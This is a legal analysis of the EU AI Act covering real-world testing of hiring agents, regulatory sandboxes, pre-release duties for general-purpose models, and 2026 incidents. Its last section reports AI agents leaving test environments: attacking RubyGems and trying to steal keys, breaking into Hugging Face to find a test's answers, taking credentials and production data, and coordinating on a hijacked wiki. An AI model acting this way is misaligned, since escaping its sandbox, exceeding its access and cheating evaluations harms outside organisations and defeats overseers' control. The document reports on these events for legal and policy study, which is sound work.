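| Approved plan | Submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test takes place. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval |
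| Registration | Register the test and obtain an identification number; special rules apply to critical infrastructure and to some systems for law enforcement and migration |
| Presence in the EU | Have an establishment or a legal representative in the EU |
| Data transfers | Send test data outside the EU only with the safeguards that EU law requires |
| Time limit | Finish within six months, or within twelve if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why it needs more time |
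| Vulnerable people | Give appropriate protection to people who are vulnerable because of age or disability |
| Deployers | Inform participating deployers, give them instructions and agree on who is responsible for what |
| Informed consent | Obtain consent from the people who take part, with an exception for some law enforcement tests |
| Oversight | Have qualified people, at the company and the deployer, oversee the test effectively |
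| Reversible effects | Make sure that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions |
| Incidents | Report serious incidents, and reduce the danger immediately or else suspend or end the test |

The real-world testing plan describes the test's aims, methods, location, duration, participants and monitoring. Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to specify these elements in more detail. The Commission's draft rules on sandboxes state only that a sandbox plan must include the testing plan if the project involves real-world tests, and don't specify the elements further.

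Before the test, a company seeking consent under Article 61 must explain the test's purpose and duration, any possible inconvenience, and how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. It must also tell people that they can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. People who withdraw can also demand that the company delete their personal data. This consent is separate from the legal basis that data protection law requires for using the data.

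Consent is harder to organise for an agent than for a program that only produces scores, because an agent may contact people the company didn't anticipate. Article 3(58) defines a subject as a natural person who "participates" in the test. A nurse whose application the agent reads is clearly a subject. If the agent e-mails her former manager to check a date, it's doubtful whether the manager participates in the test, but the agent has still contacted someone who never agreed to it. The company can avoid the problem by blocking messages to anyone who hasn't consented.

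Reversibility is also harder to ensure for an agent that sends e-mails than for a system whose scores an officer can delete. Article 60's reversibility requirement mentions only predictions, recommendations and decisions, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover an agent's actions. That reading would exclude the outputs that matter most for agents, and an agent that sends a rejection is carrying out a decision anyway. The hospital can reverse a rejection while the post is still open, but it can't take back a letter telling a nurse's employer that the nurse wants to leave, so the test should not allow the agent to send one.

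The time limit is rather short compared with test periods in other sandboxes. In a 2020 World Bank study of 73 fintech sandboxes, tests lasted between three months and two years, and more than two-thirds lasted at least one year. Tests inside a regulatory sandbox must also meet the conditions of Article 60, but Article 76(2) allows the authority to waive the time limit.

Article 60 applies only to high-risk agents. Maria's flat-hunting agent could be tested on real landlords inside a regulatory sandbox, but the Act has no procedure for the same test outside one. The agent's provider would have to decide whether a trial outside the sandbox already counts as a release. If it does, the provider would mainly have to meet the transparency duties.

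### When a test counts as a release

Under Article 3(57), quoted in full on the EU AI Act online edition's page *Article 60a*, a test takes place in real-world conditions if a company leaves the laboratory or simulation and tries out an AI system, for a limited time, on the task it is meant to do. The test must aim to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the Act. It does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, "provided that all the conditions laid down in Article 57 or 60 are fulfilled".

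A pilot must be a real attempt to learn about the system. If a software company charges a hospital full price for six months and collects no data, the pilot is a sale, even if the company calls it a test in the contract.

Article 3(57) doesn't specify what follows if a company fails to meet one of its conditions. The better view is that the company loses the provision's protection, and the ordinary definitions then determine whether the test counts as a release. The provision only protects certain tests from counting as a release, and it doesn't automatically turn all others into releases.

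The two views would give the same result in most pilots. A company that gives its agent to a hospital for first use for its intended purpose has put the agent into service, unless Article 3(57) exempts the test. The views differ if the company runs the agent itself on real job applications and gives the hospital only a statistical report. If the company forgot to register this test, it has breached Article 60, but it has not supplied the agent to a deployer or used it to fill its own vacancies.

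If "all the conditions" is read strictly, one missing consent form would make a hospital pilot count as a release. That seems too harsh for a small mistake. Article 76 allows an authority that finds a breach of Article 60 or 61 to suspend or end the test, or to order the company to change it. The legislators evidently expected companies to fix some faulty tests, so an authority would probably ask for the missing form first. It would have much less reason to be lenient with a company that never submitted a testing plan.

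Whether a company is testing an agent or releasing it affects the fine. From December 2027, authorities can fine a company under Article 99(4) for releasing a high-risk agent without a conformity assessment, but that provision doesn't list breaches of Article 60's testing rules. The penalty for a faulty test that is not a release depends on national law, unless the AI Office supervises the company.

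### Does Article 60 apply yet?

Article 60 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It is in Chapter VI, and in the Digital Omnibus the European Parliament and Council postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Digital Policy Alert's database entry *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* gives the same date. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog also rejects the claim that the whole chapter on sandboxes has been postponed to 2027.

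It makes more sense to apply Article 60 now to any system with a use listed in Annex III than to wait until Article 6 applies. Article 60 concerns high-risk systems, and no system is legally high-risk before then, so on a literal reading nobody could use it for the hiring agent until December 2027. But companies need the tests to prepare for the high-risk rules, and in July 2026 the legislators extended Article 60 to products such as medical devices without postponing the extension.

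Few companies need Article 60 yet. The software company can sell the hiring agent today without a conformity assessment, so it would break no high-risk rule even if an authority treated its pilot as a release.

Companies have a reason to avoid Article 60 until the high-risk rules start. A test that meets the article's conditions doesn't count as a release, so it doesn't qualify the agent for the exemption for agents released before December 2027, whereas an ordinary pilot at a hospital may. If companies do avoid Article 60, the applicants in their pilots would lack the Act's rights to refuse the test and have its results reversed.

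### Cars, aircraft and machinery

Article 60 doesn't cover products under Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and now machinery. The 2026 amendment added Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of the AI in such products. A state that allows them must first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. The company and the responsible authority must agree on a testing plan, and authorities must help to remove practical obstacles, for example to using public roads.

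Most of the conditions in Article 60 carry over, including consent, oversight, the time limit and incident reporting. The exceptions are tacit approval, registration and the condition that people can reverse the system's decisions, which would make little sense for an agent that brakes a car. On a public road, the company can get consent from passengers but can't ask every pedestrian. The Act's definition of a subject probably leaves pedestrians out, so the framework has to protect them in other ways, such as speed limits or a safety driver.

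Regulatory sandboxes will be available for these products only once the EU has added the AI Act's requirements to the law for each sector. Until then, a company that wants to test an agent in a warehouse robot depends on Article 60a and machinery law.

### A pilot with real applicants

Suppose that in March 2028 the software company wants to test an unreleased hiring agent at a hospital in Seville. The hospital has ten vacancies and expects 200 applications from nurses.

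In the lawful version, the company sends the Spanish authority a plan for a four-month test, waits for approval, and registers the test. It signs an agreement with the hospital that makes two personnel officers responsible for oversight. The hospital asks every nurse for consent, and 150 agree.

The other 50 must not suffer any disadvantage, but officers who saw scores for only some nurses might unconsciously favour one group. To avoid this, they could assess all 200 applications before seeing any scores, then use the scores only to look again at nurses they may have underrated, along with an equal share of those who refused. The hospital should also tell applicants that refusing won't count against them, because those who badly want a job may not feel free to say no.

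The agent drafts rejections, but the mail server holds each one until an officer releases it. The hospital waits two weeks before filling the last posts so that a nurse can ask it to disregard her score while posts are still open. If a nurse withdraws from the test in the second month, the company deletes her data at her request and the officers continue with her application by hand. If the officers find that the agent has discriminated against older nurses, the company must report a serious incident and either correct the agent or stop the test.

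In the unlawful version, the company gives the hospital a free "beta" and submits no testing plan. The only notice to applicants is a line at the bottom of the hospital's careers page that mentions "innovative tools". The agent rejects 120 nurses by itself. The pilot doesn't qualify for the exemption in Article 3(57), so the company has put a high-risk system into service without a conformity assessment. The hospital has also breached its duties as a deployer, because it assigned nobody to oversee the agent and didn't properly inform the applicants.

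If the same "beta" ran in December 2026, it would breach none of the high-risk rules. But the agent would still have to identify itself as AI when it wrote to the nurses, and data protection and anti-discrimination law would apply.

A third version is harder to classify. The agent scores live applications in the background, but nobody at the hospital sees the scores until the hospital has filled the posts, so they don't influence any decision about the nurses. The company could call this a simulation and rely on Article 2(8), as it could if it tested the agent on old applications. But the agent is reading current data in a working personnel department, and it would become a real selection tool if even one officer looked at the scores. The company would be safer with an approved plan, unless it can technically prevent the hospital from seeing the scores.

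### Do regulatory sandboxes give companies any real leeway?

Legal scholars disagree about whether a regulatory sandbox must relax the law. Ranchordás describes sandboxes as legal experiments that temporarily waive or modify rules. The first sandboxes, in finance, let companies serve real customers without meeting every normal requirement. Data protection authorities in France, Norway and elsewhere run sandboxes that only offer advice, because EU data protection law doesn't allow them to waive its rules.

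Sandboxes under the AI Act are closer to the advisory kind. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no relief, and the legislators added the protection from fines during negotiations. Sceptics doubt that this protection achieves much, because most of the Act's requirements start only when a provider releases a system, and a sandbox project takes place before that. A company that tests its agent on fictional nurses has hardly any duties under the Act at that stage, so it gains little from the protection.

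The protection from fines could matter more under other laws. Data protection law applies as soon as a company uses personal data, even in a laboratory, and the fines can be large. However, it's uncertain whether the AI Act can stop a data protection authority from imposing them. Under Article 2(7), as amended in 2026, the Act doesn't affect data protection law, apart from the Act's Articles 4a and 59. The protection is in Article 57, which isn't one of the exceptions. A participant could argue that Article 57(12) deals with this exact situation and would otherwise have almost no effect. A careful company would ask the data protection authority for a written commitment before it starts.

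The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog argues that asking what may be tested is too narrow, and that the Act builds an "experimental infrastructure" that determines where companies experiment, whose knowledge counts and who bears the uncertainty. Authorities are meant to learn from sandboxes, and their annual reports can recommend changes to the Act. This fairly describes the law's aims, but there is little evidence on whether the approach works, since many sandboxes don't exist yet and participants can keep their exit reports confidential.

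EU policy on sandboxes in general is becoming more flexible. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes a recommendation the Commission proposed in September as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. On 4 December, the Council said that member states had agreed on common principles and that temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements can apply within a sandbox (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). But the recommendation is not binding, so it cannot add exemptions to the AI Act.

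The sceptics are largely right about laboratory tests. The Act gives companies much more leeway in Article 3(57), which lets them test a high-risk system on real people before a conformity assessment. Article 60 also allows this outside a sandbox, where companies can probably start sooner. A company that already understands its legal duties may therefore see little reason to apply for a sandbox, unless it needs more than a year for its tests or wants protection from fines.

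## Do the duties on general-purpose models begin before release?

According to the European Commission, the duties for the most capable general-purpose models begin while the developer is still training them. The text of the AI Act supports this reading fairly well for a model that the developer later releases, but only weakly for one that never leaves the company.

The timing of the duties on general-purpose models matters because the most capable agents run on these models, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for them since 2 August 2026. By contrast, no agent can be high-risk before December 2027, and many agents for programming or research never will be.

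### Which models carry systemic risk

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if training it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only play chess or transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much computation went into training it.

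Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The Commission associates 10^23 operations with a model of about one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples, so a model with ten times as many of each would reach 10^25.

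The count includes later training, such as the training that turns a language model into a capable agent, and the computation used to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the count includes the computation for all 100. It excludes computation used for tests and failed experiments.

Developers reserve computing capacity in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced if it supplies evidence, but it can't argue that its safety measures have removed the risk. Its duties continue while the Commission decides.

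The threshold may soon cover too many models. Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for model providers. In an accompanying statement, they wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. The Commission can adjust the threshold without a new law.

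The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's autonomy and use of tools. A fairly small model that can work for days with a browser and a command line could therefore qualify. The additional duties apply once the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

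### When the builder of an agent is responsible for the model

Most companies that build agents use another company's model and have no duties for that model. Under the guidelines, a company that retrains a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the retraining uses more than about a third of the original training computation. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold would be about 10^25 operations. The company behind the hiring agent would use far less than that to train a model on a few thousand nurses' CVs.

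A company can also become the model's provider if it sells an agent built on the model in the EU even though the developer has clearly excluded use there. The company would then have to document a model it did not train and, if the model carries systemic risk, assess that risk too.

### What Article 55 requires

Providers of models with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
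- track, document and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks and theft.

These duties are in addition to the usual documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models. Releasing the model under an open-source licence does not remove the additional duties.

The Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice requires signatories to always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must consider whether the model can act autonomously, plan far ahead, use tools and evade oversight. Their evaluations must also match how they expect people to use the model, including its tools, so a developer that plans to sell a coding agent can't test the model only in a chat window.

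### The Commission's case for an early start

In its guidelines, the European Commission says that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". Any later work the developer does on the model, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle, and the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout it. In September 2026, the Commission told the news site Tech Policy Press that the duties last until the model's "retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

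The Commission relies on Recitals 114 and 115, which mention measures along the entire lifecycle. Article 52(1) supports its position better because it is binding, unlike the recitals. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that their model will reach the threshold, which would normally happen before training ends. A duty to notify at that point makes little sense if the Act does not cover a model until its release.

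The purpose of the rules also supports starting the duties before release. A thief can copy a model as easily before its release as after, so security measures that began on release day would not prevent earlier thefts.

### The case against

The articles on scope, however, suggest that the duties do not begin before release. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, and under Article 3(3) a company is a model's provider only if it does so. During pre-training, nobody has yet placed the model on the market. The exceptions for work before release in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) support this reading.

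Recitals cannot override articles, and *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a series of judgments by the EU's Court of Justice on this point. Recitals 114 and 115 can therefore help interpret Article 55, but they can't extend the Act to companies that Article 2 leaves out.

Article 52(1) is harder for opponents to explain, but they could read it as a special rule that gives the Commission early warning without starting the other duties. This seems the most natural way to reconcile the articles. A developer that plans to release a model in the EU would have to notify the Commission during training, but it remains doubtful whether all of Article 55 applies from the same day.

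The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A developer that disagrees with them can ignore the early duties and contest any fine in court, or comply and leave the question unresolved. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model that a company is still testing.

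### If the developer releases the model later

Even if the duties begin only on release, they can affect the model's development, because a provider that must have evaluated its model by release day has to do that work beforehand. The same is true of the tests that Article 9 requires for the hiring agent.

This works well for evaluations and documentation, but badly for security and incidents. Suppose thieves copy an unreleased model in March and the developer releases it in September. If Article 55 applied in March, the developer had to protect the model and report the theft. If the duties began in September, it had no deadline for reporting the theft, and a fine for its poor security in March would punish conduct that the Act did not regulate at the time. The developer would still have to take the theft into account when it assessed the model's risks for the release.

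The dispute matters less for new versions of a model that is already on the market. The European Commission treats all versions that a developer builds from the same pre-training run as one model. If the developer has released one version in the EU and is testing the next, the Commission can argue that the model is already on the market and that Article 2(8) no longer covers it. The developer could reply that, according to Recital 97, fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one. The Commission applies this part of the recital only to changes made by other companies, but the recital doesn't contain that limit.

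The Commission's broad view of what counts as one model can also help developers. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply this later deadline to the model's whole lifecycle. A developer that released a model in May 2025 could therefore claim the extra time for a much more capable version released in 2026, as long as both come from the same pre-training run.

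### If the model never leaves the company

If nobody places a model on the market, it has no provider under Article 3(3), so nobody owes the duties in Article 55. The Commission's view of the lifecycle doesn't solve this problem, because it concerns when a provider's duties begin, not who is a provider. Pistillo also separates the question of what a company owes before releasing a model that the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers purely internal use.

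The guidelines treat some internal use as a form of release. The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This turns the exception for internal processes in Recital 97 into a positive rule. An unreleased model that writes most of the code for a company's products could therefore be on the market. But the Commission adds that its examples must fit the definitions in Article 3, which require supply on the EU market. Such supply is hard to show if all the staff who use the model are in California.

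A developer may also not know yet whether it will release a model. The guidelines expect early notification from developers that train a model "with a view to placing it on the market". A developer that notifies the Commission and then cancels the release will have carried out a provider's duties without becoming a provider. Another developer could train a very large model, call it an experiment, and notify the Commission only once it has decided to sell the model. The Commission could make this tactic harder to use by presuming that a company that sells its other models in the EU intends to sell the next one too.

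### What signatories promise before release

The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, deals with development much more directly than the Act does. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed this code, which is separate from the one on marking AI-generated content. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that its Safety and Security chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

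| Stage | What signatories must do |
|---|---|
| After notifying the Commission | Complete a written safety framework within four weeks, and at least two weeks before release |
| During development | Run short evaluations at set points, such as after a certain amount of training or when more people get access |
| While the model is unreleased | Encrypt it, record where every copy is, restrict access, and isolate it so that it cannot easily copy itself elsewhere |
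| Before release | Carry out a full risk assessment, normally with independent evaluators |
| By release | Give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable |

A signatory acting in good faith may send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it provides a shorter one at once. The security measures do not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download.

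Under Measure 4.2, signatories may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. The chapter's glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use of the model. A company that finds an unacceptable risk halfway through training must reduce it before continuing, even if no customer will have access for months. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It has to justify them and include a safety margin, and the AI Office can read the justification.

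The rules for internal use are weaker than they appear from Measure 4.2. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before release and after certain later changes, but the chapter doesn't expressly require one before staff start using a new model. A company might rely on the short evaluations for months while the model writes code or helps to train its successor. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or test other models, but much of that use may be over by the time the AI Office reads the report.

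A signatory could also argue, though weakly, that its unreleased model is not a "model" under the code. The definitions in Article 3 of the Act take precedence in the code, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for development before release. But the signatories expressly recognise that their risk management includes development before release, and if the exclusion applied, their promises about unreleased models would cover almost nothing.

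### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Signatories must send a first report to the AI Office within these limits:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model or its copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

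The time limit for reporting starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a reporting form in November 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

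The five-day deadline has no counterpart in Article 73, which sets the deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Commission reads Article 55 itself as covering serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its infrastructure, so providers that have not signed the code must also report them, although the code's fixed deadline does not bind them.

Signatories promise to report incidents throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission interprets to include training. They don't have to report each near miss separately, but they may have to update the Model Report if a near miss undermines their reasons for calling the risks acceptable.

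### What signing changes

Signing this code has much the same effect as signing the code on marking AI-generated content. The European Commission mainly checks whether signatories keep to the code, while other providers have to show compliance in other ways. The Commission may also count signatories' commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the duties in that chapter.

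Providers that don't sign can also expect more requests for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

Unlike a harmonised standard, the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, and a breach of the code isn't always a breach of the Act. Suppose a signatory skips an evaluation that it had promised to run during training. If Article 55 already applied at that point, the omission is good evidence of an infringement. If Article 55 applies only from release, the signatory has broken a promise, but the Commission could fine it only for a failure that continued after release. Signing therefore gives the Commission more information about unreleased models, but doesn't settle whether the Commission can penalise conduct before release.

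The Commission could make the code generally valid in the EU through an implementing act. That would extend it to companies that never signed, but an implementing act cannot widen the scope of the AI Act either.

### Powers, fines and staff

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had four main powers over providers of general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office:

- Under Article 91, it can request documents and information.
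- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model and demand access to it.
- Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine.

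The AI Office quickly used the first of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Restriction, withdrawal and recall are of little use against an unreleased model, because there is nothing to remove from the market. Information requests and evaluations would be more useful. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this depends on the same disputed question of when a developer becomes a provider. The Commission is in a stronger position if the developer already has another model on the EU market. It can then ask how the company manages risks in general, and the company's framework has to cover the models it is developing.

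Even for released models, a recall may be less effective than it seems. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is using another. Pandit suggests that regulators specify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until the provider fixes the problem.

The AI Office also needs to find out what happens inside companies. The experts who drafted the Safety and Security chapter recommended a whistleblower channel, and the Commission has since opened one, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Companies that build agents on another developer's model have their own complaints procedure and can report missing documentation, but they will seldom know anything about an unreleased model. The developer's employees are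 probably the best source on those models.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that uses the new powers had 36 staff in July 2026. The drafters had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit and for much higher pay to attract technical experts. With ten providers to supervise, the unit would have fewer than four people for each, and checking models in training as well as those on sale would add considerably to their work.

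## Does the Act apply when an agent under test reaches outside systems?

It is doubtful whether the AI Act applies when an agent under test gets into somebody else's computer system, because most of the Act's duties depend on release, and an escape is not a release. The European Commission still thinks it can act. Its best argument relies on duties that large developers already have for the models they sell, and it is stronger for some of the models in the 2026 incidents than for others.

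### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got out of their test environments and into the systems of outside organisations.

In May, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a website where programmers download free software components. Nobody could open a new account there for four days from 12 May, and Ruby Central, which runs the site, had to delete over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). The source of the attack became public only in September, through outside researchers' findings, described in Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI then confirmed the incident to the news agency AFP, saying the agents had used the site only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information. In *OpenAI agents carried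 out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) notes that, according to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its role, and he adds that the agents also tried to steal access keys. It is unclear which model the agents ran on.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and made it public. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. The models had also used four accounts at other online services. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided they didn't need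 to stop the evaluation.

OpenAI identified one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and described another as "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that it had already released Sol. It later said that the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI's summary of its findings, attributes the incident mainly to this prototype.

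OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the most serious one, in which a model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's production data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, knew that this was false. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic doesn't date the individual runs, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were on the market at the time. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations,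 though it could initially reach only two of the organisations. Neither of those two had noticed anything.

According to Soares, Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had treated the login details it used as within the scope of the test. It is unclear which Gemini model this was or whether Google had released it.

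Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions a report to the AI Office in its July statement, though both voluntarily gave the office some documents.

### What the Commission has done so far

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed no formal report on RubyGems |
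| 9 October | The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, meets to discuss losses of control |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that the AI Office has sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings may open in December or January |

The August requests went beyond the companies that had reported incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, said they went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the requests covered external evaluation, monitoring, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

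Sources differ on when the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office sent the requests because it found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Virkkunen spoke about requests in Dublin the same day, but she named no company and listed the same three subjects as in August, so she may have meant the August requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests to October and adds that the Commission wanted details of the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Such specific questions suggest a second round of requests in the autumn, though this isn't certain.

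According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report. Euractiv and Soares both write that the Act required one. That is less certain than they suggest, because it assumes that the Act applied, and Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

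OpenAI did file an incident report in another case. Its agents had spent two months on an abandoned German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts and passed messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission would not say when it received the report. It is also unclear which duty OpenAI meant to fulfil. The filing suggests that OpenAI considers at least some incidents of this kind relevant to the EU's rules, but it may have filed only because it had signed the code of practice for general-purpose models.

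On 4 December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the two companies' replies. Two days later, Stanciuc still described the proceedings as in preparation. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

### The argument that the Act does not apply

The argument against applying the Act has three premises:

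1. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release.
2. The developers had not released the models.
3. A model's escape does not count as its release.

If all three are true, the developers had no duties under the Act in these tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said the legislators had not foreseen escapes during testing. Küsters, who works at the think tank cep, makes the same argument about reporting in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. He points out that Article 55(1)(c)'s duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market, and concludes that it probably doesn't cover the Hugging Face incident.

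The first premise is correct for a closed test. Breaking into Hugging Face, however, was arguably no longer "testing", since OpenAI had never planned to test its models there. Even if the exemption didn't cover the break-in, the Commission would still have to show that OpenAI had breached a duty in another article.

The second premise is the weakest. Küsters writes that the affected model was unreleased, which is true of OpenAI's prototype but apparently not of GPT-5.6 Sol. It may not be true of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 either.

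The third premise is strong. Both forms of release, putting into service and placing on the market, require someone to supply the product, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. A break-in was also not the intended purpose of its models. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service, which if anything understates the problem.

So far, this argument comes from outside experts. OpenAI and Anthropic have not made it in their statements on the incidents, which do not mention the AI Act. On its page about responsible AI in Europe, OpenAI promises to keep strengthening its compliance with the Act and asks for flexible rules. The companies may have relied on Article 2(8) in their replies to the AI Office, but those replies are not public.

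### Does an effect on the EU market bring the Act into play?

An unnamed Commission official answered the critics in broad terms, telling Euronews that "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The official cited Hugging Face as an example. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews added that the platform operates worldwide and that the incident also affected customers in the EU. It also reported that the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that this interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

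The comparison with a virus makes sense as policy. A closed test normally harms nobody outside the company, which is a good reason to leave it unregulated. That reason no longer applies once the model has entered someone else's database.

The text of the Act doesn't support the official's view, however. Article 2(1) doesn't list harm in the EU among the grounds on which the Act applies. The official's words resemble Article 3(65), which defines a systemic risk partly by its "significant impact on the Union market". But that definition concerns the risks a provider must deal with, and it doesn't make anyone a provider.

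Article 2(1)(c), the rule on output used in the EU, also does little to bring this case under the Act. An agent's actions on Hugging Face's servers could count as its output, but customers in the EU were affected by that output rather than using it. The rule also covers only AI systems, so at most it would impose the few duties for systems that aren't high-risk. Article 55 would still not apply.

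The official's view also differs from the Commission's own guidelines, under which a provider's duties begin with the large pre-training run. If the guidelines are right, the Act already applies during testing, and an escape doesn't change that. The official may have been explaining when the Commission will choose to enforce the duties. That would be a reasonable policy, since it wouldn't interfere with ordinary tests. But if a company went to court, the Commission would still have to defend its disputed view of when the duties begin.

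### Was it testing in real-world conditions?

The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could therefore argue that a test loses the exemption when the agent starts to act on real systems.

The OpenAI and Anthropic tests are hard to classify as testing in real-world conditions, because Article 3(57) requires such testing to examine a system for its intended purpose and aim to gather reliable data. Both companies planned closed tests and were not trying to collect data on how their models behave in outside systems. The task in Anthropic's tests was to find hidden information in a fictional network, which is hardly the intended purpose of a general assistant.

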